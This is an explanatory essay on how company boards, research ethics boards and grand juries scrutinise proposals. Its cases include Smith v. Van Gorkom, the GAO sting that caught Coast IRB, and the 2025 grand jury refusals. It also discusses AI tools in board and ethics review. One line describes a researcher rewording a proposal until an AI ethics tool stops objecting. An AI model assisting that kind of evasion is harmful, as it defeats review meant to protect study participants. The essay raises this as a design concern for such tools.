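Boards that vote the same way can work very differently. Two of the chief executives wanted to offer early retirement to a substantial number of employees, at heavy cost. In one company, a director asked how this compared with the cost of hiring new people. The chief executive gave a single total without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost immediately, without knowing much about it. In the other, the chief executive provided a detailed breakdown, but the directors also asked who would qualify and which professions the company would hire from. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after receiving the answers and discussing them.

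Two other boards thought the proposed annual budget was far too high. One made the chief executive prepare a smaller budget. At the other company, the chief executive said he considered the board's interference close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget, which counts as agreement. The minutes contain many such arguments, and directors who lost them often voted with the majority anyway.

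### Two readings of the same minutes

Economists have modeled boards in two main ways. In managerial models, the board helps run the company, for example by choosing between projects. In supervisory models, it watches the chief executive and decides whether to keep him. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that about two-thirds of the issues in the board minutes they studied were supervisory, such as audits, contracts and staff benefits. They call the boards "active monitors" because the directors also asked for information and changed some proposals.

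The strongest evidence for this description is how chief executives left. Four of the eleven companies replaced theirs during the year or were doing so, and in at least two cases the board had pushed out someone who appeared to leave voluntarily. One of these chief executives was good at launching projects but bad at daily operations. The operational figures got so bad that he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, some directors told him privately that he wasn't the right person, and he found a job elsewhere. The company thanked him publicly. Outsiders would not have known that the board had acted, although the directors were also slow to respond when he stopped reporting the figures.

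The 63% can be read less favorably, because the average meeting dealt with about six issues and a single action on any of them was enough to count. The boards took at least one of these actions on 19.2% of issues. If they had picked that share of issues at random, about 72% of six-issue meetings would have included an action (1 − 0.808^6). In the remaining 37% of actual meetings, the directors requested nothing further, changed nothing and followed the chief executive in every vote.

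Some of the actions were also small. Revising a few details of a lease counted as an initiative, and a request for information counted even if the directors never got an answer.

The boards were least assertive on business decisions, departing from the chief executive's proposal in only about two of 192. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner and told the board about it as an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Some directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. When the parties preparing one company's financial reports disagreed about assumptions that would change the results dramatically, the board refused for several months to choose between them.

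The boards gave the least attention to decisions that a committee had already made. They ratified 58 of these after only a brief presentation, requested no further information on any of them and changed one. This is partly true by definition, because Schwartz-Ziv coded a committee's decision differently if the board discussed it again. Still, these ratifications resemble the items on a consent agenda.

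The researchers' breakdown by topic adds up to 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates, but they report these totals the other way round when they use them as further support for their supervisory reading. Most of the items were therefore formal decisions, though nearly a quarter of those decisions were formalities such as approving old minutes. Even without the formalities, the boards departed from the chief executive's proposal in only about 3% of decisions.

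As with councils, the low refusal rate doesn't show how careful the boards were, because nobody knows how many of the proposals were faulty. A board that asks for more information on 8% of issues could be catching almost every serious fault or almost none.

### Which boards ask more

In the volunteer's dilemma, adding members doesn't increase the total amount of reading, but the Israeli boards were somewhat more active when more directors attended. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach estimate that with each additional director, a board was about 20% more likely to depart from the chief executive's proposal and about 28% more likely to split its vote. The second figure is partly mechanical, since one dissenter is enough to split a vote and a larger board has more potential dissenters.

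Boards with a larger proportion of outside directors took fewer initiatives, requested less information and departed less often from the chief executive's proposals, even though such directors are supposed to be less dependent on management. Outside directors may know too little about the company to see what to ask, but with only eleven companies in the sample, something else about those boards could also explain the pattern.

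In *Gender and Board Activeness*, Schwartz-Ziv (2017) returned to the same minutes to examine the mix of men and women. About 37% of these companies' directors were women, which is unusual. When at least three women and three men attended, the board was at least 79% more likely to request information or take an initiative. A board that would otherwise do so on 10% of issues would do so on about 18%. Women in particular became more active when at least three of them attended. This fits an older theory that people in a small minority contribute less because the group treats them as representatives of their category.

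Certain directors may attend when they expect an important meeting, which would make the mix of directors present look more influential than it is. Directors earned a fee for each meeting, so they had more reason to come to a board meeting if they also had a committee meeting that day. Schwartz-Ziv therefore used invitations to same-day committee meetings to predict who would attend, and the result held. This method works only if the committee schedule has no other connection to how active the board is, and a company might well schedule committees on days when the board has a heavy agenda.

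*Does Critical Mass Matter?* drew on interviews with 46 directors and other insiders and found more limited support for critical mass theory than other recent interview studies had. More active boards also don't necessarily make better decisions. Schwartz-Ziv cites research on Norway, where a 40% quota for women led companies to appoint younger and less experienced directors, and the companies' profitability and market value fell in the short term. Norway's boards changed suddenly, however, whereas the Israeli companies had had many women directors for almost two decades.

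### Chinese directors who vote no

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, along with the director's name and reasons. Independent directors have no material business ties to the company. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every such case from 2004 to 2012. They found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings, about 0.6% of all board meetings. A survey of Chinese companies found an average of 3.6 proposals per meeting, which implies that an independent director opposed or abstained on roughly one proposal in 400.

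To find out who dissents, the researchers compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal. Since the company, the proposal and the date are identical, only differences between the directors can explain the difference in their votes. This left 721 proposals and 2,623 votes, of which 34.1% were dissenting. The researchers found that:

- a director who was ten years older than a colleague was about 2.8 percentage points less likely to dissent
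- a director in her first three-year term was about five points less likely to dissent than one in her second, which is the last the law allows
- a director with considerably more favorable or neutral press coverage (one standard deviation) was about four points more likely to dissent
- lawyers were the most likely to dissent and chief executives or chairs of other companies the least
- directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as a shared hometown or former employer, were less likely to dissent

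Jiang and colleagues conclude that directors object more when they care more about their reputation outside the company than about management's favor. The difference between terms supports this well, because a first-term director still needs management's support to be reappointed. The result held when the researchers accounted for experience in the industry, which makes it less likely that second-term directors object more simply because they know the company better.

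The method shows which director objects when at least one does, but it provides no information about bad proposals that everyone approved.

Of the 859 proposals that drew dissent, 92% passed anyway. Dissent mattered because it warned people outside the boardroom. Around the announcement, the company's shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average, newspapers wrote much more about the company, banks lent it less, and the regulator almost always investigated. Some of these reactions may have been to the underlying trouble rather than the vote. Still, a Chinese director who lost the vote could alert shareholders, while an Israeli director who voted no in a confidential meeting could influence only the people in the room.

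About 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of colleagues who hadn't dissented. But within three years, dissenters gained on average 0.15 more seats on other boards than those colleagues did. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, however, reports that vigilant Chinese directors got no reward in the long run, perhaps because companies prefer directors who don't look too closely.

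Penalties give directors another reason to object. When regulators punished a company, they also penalized 43.9% of its independent directors, but only about 31% of those who had dissented. A colleague's dissent seems to have protected directors nearly as well, though the evidence for this is weaker. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, since one person risks her seat and the whole board benefits. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese directors vote against management more often after they see another director in their network punished for negligence, and that the effect lasts.

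### The two-hour meeting at Trans Union

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985, is the best-known case of a court punishing directors for approving something they hadn't examined. Jerome Van Gorkom was the chief executive of Trans Union, a large railcar-leasing company, and wanted to sell it. Justice Horsey set out the facts in the majority opinion.

Van Gorkom chose a price of $55 a share, when the stock traded at about $38. He had not worked out what the company was worth. His finance staff had made rough calculations of what price a buyer could pay off with the company's own cash flow, and he asked the controller to test whether $55 was feasible. He then proposed it himself to Jay Pritzker, a well-known investor, at Pritzker's home. Events moved quickly from there:

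- **Thursday, September 18, 1980:** Pritzker was ready to pay $55 and wanted the board's decision by Sunday evening.
- **Friday, September 19:** Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day without telling most of the directors why. He didn't invite the company's investment bank.
- **Saturday, 11 a.m.:** He told the senior managers. Nearly all of them opposed the deal, and the chief financial officer, Donald Romans, thought the price was too low.
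- **Saturday, noon:** Van Gorkom presented the deal to the board for 20 minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. A lawyer told the directors that they might face a lawsuit if they refused the offer. After about two hours they approved it.
- **Saturday evening:** Van Gorkom signed the agreement at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera. Neither he nor any other director had read it.

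The outside directors were experienced and knew Trans Union well. Four of the five ran companies, and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. Romans told them that $55 was "at the beginning of the range" of fair prices, and that his studies were about how to finance a purchase and were not a valuation. Nobody seems to have then asked where the $55 came from. Horsey wrote that reasonable questions to Van Gorkom and Romans would have revealed how little information the board had.

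On October 8 the board approved changes to the agreement, again without seeing the text. The written changes, which arrived two days later, differed considerably from Van Gorkom's description and made it harder for Trans Union to get a better deal.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts normally leave business decisions alone, presuming that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. In Smith v. Van Gorkom, the majority held that Trans Union's directors had lost this protection because they hadn't informed themselves of the "material information reasonably available to them." It found them grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after two hours, with no prior notice and no emergency, when they didn't know the company's value or the role of its chief executive, Van Gorkom, in setting the price. The directors could rely in good faith on officers' reports,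 but a speech about a document the speaker hadn't read didn't count as a report.

A reasonable defense of the directors is that they approved a good proposal and the court punished them for poor paperwork. The shareholders got about 45% more than the market price, and the company's bank later spent three months looking for a better offer without completing one. Owners of 69.9% of the shares approved the sale. The lower court had ruled for the directors, partly because they considered the deal on three occasions over four months.

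The search for other buyers was a weak test of the price. General Electric's credit company was interested but wouldn't bid while the agreement with Pritzker remained in force. The high premium also proved little, because Trans Union's stock had long been undervalued. The price may have been fair, but the directors had no good way of knowing that on September 20, and they would have approved it even if it had been $10 a share too low.

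### Better preparation or better paperwork

Delaware Litigation's *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008) quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who considered the *Van Gorkom* ruling arguably the most important in 20th-century corporate law. Critics at the time thought it was one of the worst, while supporters welcomed the pressure it put on directors to prepare.

The financial threat to directors shrank quickly. The directors' insurer and Pritzker's side paid most of the $23.5 million settlement in the Trans Union case. In 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, as long as the directors didn't act disloyally or in bad faith, and most large companies did so.

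Courts still examine how a board reached its decision. According to RAM LLP's *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, they ask whether independent directors fully informed themselves before acting and then acted rationally. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. A board therefore needs to show that it looked for problems, but courts don't require it to have found them.

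Companies responded to Van Gorkom partly by buying more fairness opinions, letters in which an investment bank states that a price is fair (Cleveland, *An Economic and Behavioral Analysis of Investment Bankers When Delivering Fairness Opinions*). The ruling had suggested that such a letter would protect directors from liability. Cleveland also describes earlier scholars' view that bankers would risk their reputations for the large fees. Davidoff (2006), in *Fairness Opinions*, argued that courts should stop implicitly requiring the letters where the market had set the price, and should treat them in other cases as only one sign of care.

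The letters may still have some substance. Before signing one, Trans Union's bank would have had to value the company, which nobody had done. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied deals from 1996 to 2011. After accounting for differences between companies that use fairness opinions and those that don't, she found that the opinions didn't harm shareholders, contrary to earlier studies. That is some reassurance about the letters, but it doesn't show whether directors read them critically.

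Delaware courts later made it harder to win damages from directors if disinterested shareholders had freely approved a deal, which offers a rough test of whether liability affects how boards behave. If fear of damages had been making boards bargain harder, deal terms should then have become worse for shareholders. *Barking Without Biting* (2024) examined US public deals worth at least $100 million from 2010 to 2018 and found only a limited effect on contract terms and investors' returns. The threat of damages may have had little influence on boards by then. Or lawyers may have already made careful procedure routine, and boards kept following it after the threat weakened.

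The Van Gorkom ruling almost certainly led boards to hold longer meetings about mergers, with more advisers and documents. Procedural rules can prevent failures like a two-hour meeting with no papers. There is much less evidence that directors began asking better questions, and the ruling gave them little reason to change how they handle smaller proposals, which are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

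### Chatbots for board papers

More advisers and documents also mean more reading, which directors can now ask a chatbot to summarize. Companies that sell board software, such as Diligent and Nasdaq, have built summary tools into their products.

This could help directors who would otherwise skim or skip the papers. In the first early-retirement case, a chatbot might have pointed out that the chief executive gave a total without saying which costs it included, and a director could have asked before the vote. But a summary can cover only what management provides. At Trans Union the agreement arrived too late, and even a perfect summary of it wouldn't have revealed that Van Gorkom had proposed the $55 himself. If all the directors read the same summary, they also all miss what it leaves out.

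Courts could treat these summaries much as Horsey treated Van Gorkom's speech. A director who has read a good summary of a merger agreement is better informed than anyone on Trans Union's board was. Her position would be weaker if the summary left out an essential term and she had never opened the agreement. Her chat history might then become evidence of how she prepared, as the logs of city staff did in Everett and Kingsland.

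### AI systems with a seat

A few organizations have gone further and given an AI system a formal role on a board or cabinet. IHC, a large holding company in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2024 that an AI system, Aiden Insight, would attend board meetings as an observer without a vote. In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that its system, SKAI, would have a vote on the board.

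These announcements describe the systems' formal positions. They aren't evidence that any board made a better decision, or even a different one.

The vote is probably the least important part of an AI system's role on a board. The Israeli boards had about eight members and were unanimous in roughly 97% of decisions, so one more vote would hardly ever have changed the result. A system can have more influence through the information it gives directors beforehand, which doesn't require a vote. Someone may postpone a decision if the system's output shows that a contract costs more than the last three similar ones, but if the system endorses the proposal, the directors may feel that a member has already checked it. It also matters who chooses the documents the system receives, because if management does, the board gets another analysis but no new source of information.

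A company could measure how an AI system affects its board's scrutiny by coding the board's minutes, as Schwartz-Ziv did, for a year before and a year after the board starts using the system. It could also plant a few errors in the board papers in both years.

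## Research ethics boards tested with a fictitious study

In 2008, US government investigators tested three research ethics boards with a fictitious study. They invented a surgical gel, a company to sell it and a doctor to test it, then asked the boards for permission to pour the gel into women's abdomens. Two boards refused, and the third, Coast IRB, approved the study by 7 votes to 0. A company that planted errors in its board papers would be copying this method.

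### How an ethics board reviews a study

In the US, research ethics boards are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. An experiment on people needs an IRB's approval if it has federal funding or tests a product, such as a drug or medical device, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) sets out the main rules. A board must have at least five members, including a scientist and a nonscientist. Before approving a study, it must find that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent.

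A review usually runs like this:

1. The sponsor, often a drug or device company, sends the board a protocol (the detailed plan of the study), a consent form and the lead researcher's qualifications.
2. The board's staff check that the file is complete.
3. A designated reviewer with relevant expertise reads the file closely and reports to the other members.
4. The full board discusses the study and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. It looks at approved studies again at least once a year.

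### What the investigators sent

Gregory Kutz led the test for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. His team had no medical expertise. They copied the format of a real protocol from the internet and filled it with invented details about "Adhesiabloc," a gel that would supposedly help women heal after surgery.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a March 2009 hearing, describes the plan's flaws. Each patient would get a liter of the gel, but the protocol named only 2.5% of the gel's contents. The surgeon would have to leave the room while someone else poured it in. The lead researcher's forged Virginia medical license dated from 1990, although Virginia doctors must renew theirs every two years. The team also gave Coast a made-up FDA clearance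 number.

The investigators picked three commercial boards that asked for relatively little paperwork and told them in the first e-mail that they were shopping for a board.

| | Coast | Fox | Argus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main requests or objections | A consent form that a fifth-grader could read | No animal test results, no evidence that the gel was sterile | No evidence of safety, no manufacturer, hospitals or surgeons named |
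| Decision | Approved, 7–0 | Refused by staff before it reached the board | Refused unanimously |
| Questioned the forged license | No | No | No |

A Fox employee called the protocol "junk," and an Argus board member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board."

### What Coast's members checked

Coast's designated reviewer, a gynecologist named Dodd, was well qualified. He was chief of staff at a hospital and chaired its ethics board. He recognized the gel's main ingredient and knew a similar surgical product. He told his colleagues that the protocol "looks fine" and the gel was "probably very safe." The protocol mentioned animal studies, but nobody at Coast asked to see them. Coast's chair voted yes on Dodd's recommendation without reading the full protocol.

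One doctor asked whether the FDA had cleared the gel. Nobody checked with the FDA, and the doctor wrote to the other members that a lack of clearance "won't affect my recommendation."

Coast's members did examine the consent form, which matters because patients read it. But they worked on improving its wording though none of them knew what was in the liter of liquid it described. They may have been following an old habit of review boards. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report that found some boards spent only a minute or two on each study, often mostly on the consent form.

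Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, defended the approval at the hearing. A toxicologist's report he had commissioned a few days earlier found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the planned dose. That may be true of the ingredient in the protocol, but the toxicologist couldn't have assessed the other 97.5% of the gel, because the investigators had never decided what it was.

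Joanne Less of the FDA defended the system better by pointing out that a device this risky needs the FDA's approval as well as a board's, so a real company couldn't legally have started the study on Coast's vote alone. But the company itself has to apply to the FDA, and Less conceded that the agency wouldn't necessarily know if a company didn't. Coast's members, meanwhile, were relying on the FDA's review. They took the false clearance number as proof that they didn't need to assess the risk further, although the agency had never heard of the gel.

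### The end of Coast

In February 2009 the committee asked Coast for its documents on the study. Coast's staff then found within seconds that the device wasn't real, and within four or five hours that everything else was fake too. The board withdrew its approval on March 6, four months after granting it.

Dueber told the committee that the test was an illegal fraud on an innocent company. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), Coast then agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or let new people join existing ones. It was overseeing about 300 studies at the time. The FDA said it had no specific knowledge that any of them lacked adequate protection for participants. Several large customers left anyway, and Coast announced that it would close, as Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*.

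Coast admitted in a statement quoted by ProPublica that it had relied on its members' "professional credentials" to protect the system. Those credentials were real, and Dodd probably knew more about abdominal surgery than anyone at GAO.

The board had refused material before. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB Receives FDA Warning Letter* describes an earlier case in which members repeatedly turned down an advertisement. Coast's previous chief executive then had it approved through expedited review, which lets one experienced member decide alone. The person he chose had only a high school education, according to testimony at the hearing, and the other members whom the FDA interviewed didn't know about it.

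### When the applicant picks the reviewer

Most IRBs belong to universities and hospitals, and their members are largely volunteers. But companies that sponsor studies increasingly use commercial boards, according to Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*. The sponsor chooses and pays the board, so a board that rejects studies too often may lose customers.

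Coast took in $9.3 million in the year before the hearing. It advertised its speed, and its members usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a protocol. It sent Kutz's team a coupon for a free first review, worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study." Sponsors could use the coupon to compare Coast with another board, and Coast promised to destroy its files on the study if they preferred the other one.

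A sponsor with a bad study benefits from being able to choose among boards, even if most boards are strict. Suppose that one board in ten would approve the study, and that the boards decide independently. A sponsor who asks one board has a 10% chance of approval, one who asks three has a 27% chance of at least one approval, and one who asks ten has a 65% chance. In 2002 the government considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals, but it dropped the idea in 2006 because it saw little evidence that shopping around for approval was a problem.

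Kutz's team set up a fake institutional review board (IRB) whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. A real company sent it a study to approve, and the company's research coordinator said the low price and quick turnaround had appealed to the company.

Payment alone doesn't explain Coast's vote. Fox and Argus were also commercial boards, and they refused to approve the study. Coast never charged the investigators' credit card. Dueber said that board members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income. That could well be true, but a 48-hour turnaround affects their work whether or not they know the reason for it.

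Volunteer boards have a different weakness. Marjorie Speers, who ran an organization that accredits ethics programs, said in Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* that hospital boards generally don't check researchers' credentials because they assume that colleagues are qualified. Commercial boards with her organization's accreditation were often stricter about this. (None of the three in the test had it.)

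The sponsor's freedom to try another board therefore seems a bigger problem than the fee. A shared record of refusals, which Dueber said he favored, would remove much of the advantage of going to another board without changing who pays.

### From an approval rate to a detection rate

At the hearing, Representative Edward Markey read out Coast's records, which showed that it had approved all 356 protocols it reviewed in five years. Members had cast 2,492 votes, and only one was a no. Dueber disputed the count and thought Coast had turned some studies down, but he didn't know how many.

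If each member had independently voted no 1% of the time, there would have been about 25 no votes, so the members almost certainly weren't judging each study separately. As with councils and company boards, though, the votes don't show how many faulty proposals got through. They also wouldn't include a refusal like Fox's, which came from the staff.

Because GAO planted the faults itself, it could measure what share of them reviewers caught. The two main faults were a dangerous protocol, which two of the three boards caught, and a forged license, which none caught. A board can judge a study's design well and still be easy to deceive about who is running it.

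Three boards are far too few to show how common Coast's failure was. If one commercial board in ten would have approved the study, there was a 24% chance that exactly one of the three would. If half would have approved it, the chance was 38%, and if 70% would have, it was 19%, so the result is compatible with all three rates. Dueber complained that GAO should have tested 40 or 50 boards, and he was right about the statistics. If GAO had tested 50 boards and a third had approved the study, the true rate would probably lie between 20% and 46%.

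The experts disagreed about this too. Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, who ran another commercial board that was taking over some of Coast's studies, told Relias Media that there was "one bad apple." Speers thought some hospital boards could have made the same mistake, because many applicants for accreditation were unclear about what a safety monitoring plan should contain. She had seen hundreds of applications, so her view probably deserves more weight. In 2023 GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* still called for action to examine how effective the boards are.

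### Planting faults routinely

Airport security uses seeded faults every day. Software in many X-ray machines inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Over thousands of bags, this produces a detection rate for each screener. The planted pictures are also meant to keep screeners alert, since people tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. It is much harder to measure whether the pictures help screeners find real bombs, because almost no screener ever sees one.

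An ethics board may also go years without seeing a truly dangerous study, so occasional planted ones could keep its members alert in the same way. But a board handles far fewer studies than a screener handles bags. Coast approved about 70 a year, by Markey's count. Planting 20 fakes at four a year would take five years, and if the board caught 16 of them, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Planting several smaller errors in each fake would give more data, though a member who never opens the file would miss them all.

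The fakes also take up people's time. A screener loses a few seconds on a planted picture, while a volunteer could spend an evening on a study that doesn't exist. GAO decided not to apply for a federal grant with its fake study, partly because it might have displaced a real applicant. Telling members in advance that some studies will be fake, without saying which, would make the deception fairer. It might also make them read more carefully, which would help in practice but make the measured rate less typical of untested boards.

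Reviewers may also learn to look only for the kind of fault they missed in a test. After the test, Coast changed its procedures to check the things GAO had forged: FDA clearances, doctors' credentials and the sponsor's existence. Dueber said Coast had never received a fraudulent study before, so these checks would seldom have found anything. A real company with a badly designed study would have passed all of them. A useful testing program would have to keep changing the faults and include ordinary ones, such as a side effect missing from the consent form.

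### AI on both sides of the review

Boards now also receive protocols that they believe AI wrote. Thomas Harter, an IRB chair, told Kusterbeck (2025, *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*) that some submissions lead members to ask, "Who wrote this?" Members were suspicious partly because the protocols didn't follow the institution's usual format. Checking the format will catch only careless users, since a chatbot can follow a template if someone supplies it.

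AI would also make it easier to get a fictitious study like GAO's approved. Kutz's team gave up on Fox and Argus because inventing the documents the two boards wanted would have taken too much time and expertise. A chatbot can now write a plausible report on animal tests in minutes. Asking for more documents is therefore a weaker check than it was in 2008, and boards will more often need to confirm with the laboratory that the tests took place. Looking up a medical license in the state's register is still as effective as it was then.

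Researchers are testing AI as a help to reviewers as well:

- Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could accurately and consistently pick out a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese research documents.
- *EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype that gives ethics support to researchers and students in the social sciences and humanities. It lists adversarial use as a concern for further development. A researcher could, for instance, keep rewording a proposal until the system stops objecting, without making the study any safer.
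- *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seeded faults to AI reviewers, by giving them deliberately altered grant proposals. This avoids the main costs of testing people, because no volunteer loses an evening and the test can be repeated hundreds of times.

*New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight*, from Advarra, which runs commercial IRBs, repeats a warning that accountability can weaken if boards treat AI output as authoritative. A board could easily come to rely on an AI summary the way Coast's chair relied on the reviewer's recommendation.

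For a case like Coast's, the most useful tool would be a simple one that looks up each license and clearance number before the meeting. It would have found in seconds that the FDA had never cleared the gel. But one of Coast's doctors had already considered that the gel might not be cleared and decided it made no difference.

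## Grand juries and the US surveillance court

Any member of Coast's board could have called the FDA about the gel. Federal grand juries and the judges of the US surveillance court rarely have such an easy way to check what they are told, because they meet in secret and normally hear only from the government. For decades both approved almost everything. In 2025, grand juries in several cities began to refuse cases, although the rules had not changed.

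### How a federal grand jury works

A federal grand jury decides whether the government may put someone on trial for a serious crime. Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries* describes the procedure. A court summons 16 to 23 residents, who usually meet several times a month for months or years. Prosecutors present several cases in a session of about four hours. No judge presides, and no defense lawyer may attend. The jurors decide only whether there is probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime.

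An indictment needs 12 votes however many jurors attend, which is 52% of a full grand jury and 75% of the smallest one allowed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that prosecutors don't have to present evidence in the suspect's favor, but Justice Department policy tells them to do so if the evidence is substantial.

In fiscal 2024, grand juries indicted almost two people for every hour they sat. They almost never refused to indict in the years for which the government published figures. In 1991 they turned down 16 of the 25,943 matters before them, according to TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the highest count in the last published decade was 23, in 2007. In fiscal 2016, the last year with figures, grand juries refused to indict six people and indicted 55,227, or about 9,200 for each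 refusal.

The official count leaves out some refusals to indict. *Federal Justice Statistics, 2010* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2013) lists "no true bill," the formal term for a refusal, among the reasons prosecutors dropped a matter. A refusal didn't appear if prosecutors tried another grand jury or charged a lesser crime instead.

The same tables suggest that grand juries had so little to refuse because prosecutors had already screened out weak cases. In 2010 prosecutors dropped 7,127 suspects because the evidence was weak and 11 because a grand jury had refused to indict, a ratio of about 650 to 1.

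Jurors may also have read the remaining cases carefully. A former grand juror writing for Marquette University Law School recalls that the members looked for evidence on each element of every crime but refused only one charge in their whole term.

### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

Just Security's *Zero Evidence* counts at least 18 publicly reported refusals from the start of President Trump's second term to July 20, 2026. Most came from four places:

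- **Los Angeles:** After protests against immigration raids in June 2025, prosecutors filed at least 38 felony cases but reportedly got only seven indictments. Grand juries refused repeatedly, though nobody outside knows how often.
- **Washington, D.C.:** The administration sent federal officers and troops into the city in August 2025. By September, grand jurors had refused to indict in at least eight of the resulting prosecutions. They refused three times in the case of Sidney Reid, who had been filming an immigration arrest. They also refused to indict Sean Dunn, who threw a sandwich at a federal officer. In February 2026 they refused to indict six members of Congress over a video telling military personnel that they could disobey illegal orders.
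- **Chicago:** Grand juries refused in three cases that arose from protests against immigration enforcement.
- **Virginia:** In December 2025 grand juries twice refused to indict Letitia James, New York's attorney general, for mortgage fraud. A judge had dismissed an earlier indictment because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful.

That fall, grand jurors in Washington also turned down a case against Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her testimony about the January 6 riot (Raw Story, *DOJ suffers humiliating defeat as grand jury rejects bid*, 2026). On October 30 they refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment*, 2026).

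Eighteen refusals in about 18 months works out to 12 a year, which is lower than the official average of 15 a year for 2007–2016. But the official average came from prosecutors' own records, while the count of 18 includes only refusals that became public. Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One*, searched for every refusal in the year to January 2026 and could confirm them in only three of the 94 federal districts. Los Angeles wasn't one of the three, although the news had reported refusals there. The refusal involving the six members of Congress became public only because someone told journalists.

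The concentration of refusals is better evidence of a change. Grand juries in Washington alone refused to indict at least eight times within about two months, while the whole country used to average 15 refusals a year. In Lawfare, a prosecutor and a public defender called even a single refusal nearly unheard of. Still, grand juries had been indicting about 50,000 people a year, so the known refusals would barely change the national approval rate.

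### Weak cases, public controversy or distrust

Grand jurors don't publish their reasons. Political Wire's *Grand Juries Reject Charges Under Trump Crackdown* (2025) quotes The New York Times' conclusion that it is "all but impossible to know precisely" why grand jurors rejected the charges.

The cases may have been weaker. Hockeimer and Gershel's *Grand Juries* (2026) cites reports that the Justice Department had weakened its internal vetting of politically sensitive cases. Once prosecutors stopped dropping bad cases first, jurors would refuse to indict more often even if they reviewed the evidence just as they had before. Prosecutors in Virginia had reportedly found too little evidence against James before a new US attorney took over. The Bulwark's *Grand Juries Aren't 'Nullifying' Anything. They're Doing Their Jobs* likewise rejects the idea that jurors were refusing to apply laws they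 disliked.

Trial results support this explanation. Salky lists 13 jury trials for assaulting or interfering with immigration agents, and ten ended in acquittal, compared with 12% to 17% of federal trials generally in recent years. Reid's trial jury took less than two hours to acquit her of a misdemeanor. Trial jurors hear the defense, so these cases looked weak even when both sides were presented. But trial jurors come from the same public as grand jurors and may share their opinions.

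Those opinions alone could explain the refusals. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) describes them as resistance to politically motivated charges. Many jurors had presumably already heard about the sandwich or the immigration raids, so they had a source of information besides the prosecutor. However, three of the nine Washington cases on Salky's list concerned illegal gun possession, and most jurors had probably never heard of those defendants. Anger about the federal operation might still have influenced the jurors in those cases.

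The third explanation is distrust of the prosecutors. In an interview published by Salon (2026), former federal judge John E. Jones III discussed the administration's loss of credibility with judges and grand juries. Courts normally presume that government lawyers act properly, but several judges have said that they no longer do. "High deference is out; trust, but verify is in," wrote Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge in Washington. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this change, since checking a proposal becomes more worthwhile when you doubt that the proposer shares your aims. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from judges, though, and jurors may not have known about the incidents that upset the judges.

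Weak cases probably explain the most, given the acquittals, but no single explanation is enough. In January 2026 a magistrate judge in Minnesota refused arrest warrants for five people, including the former CNN anchor Don Lemon, over a protest in a church, because he found no probable cause. Nine days after prosecutors had applied for the warrants, a grand jury indicted all five under the same standard, even though the case was famous and a judge had found it weak. The prosecutors may have gathered more evidence by then, but nobody argued to the jurors that it was still too little.

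### Asking again after a refusal

A grand jury's refusal to indict doesn't always end a case. In Washington, a second grand jury indicted a man in one of the gun cases after the first had refused. In another, prosecutors went from a federal grand jury to a local one and got an indictment. Prosecutors can try another grand jury much as a sponsor can try another ethics board, but they can also try to change the minds of jurors who refused.

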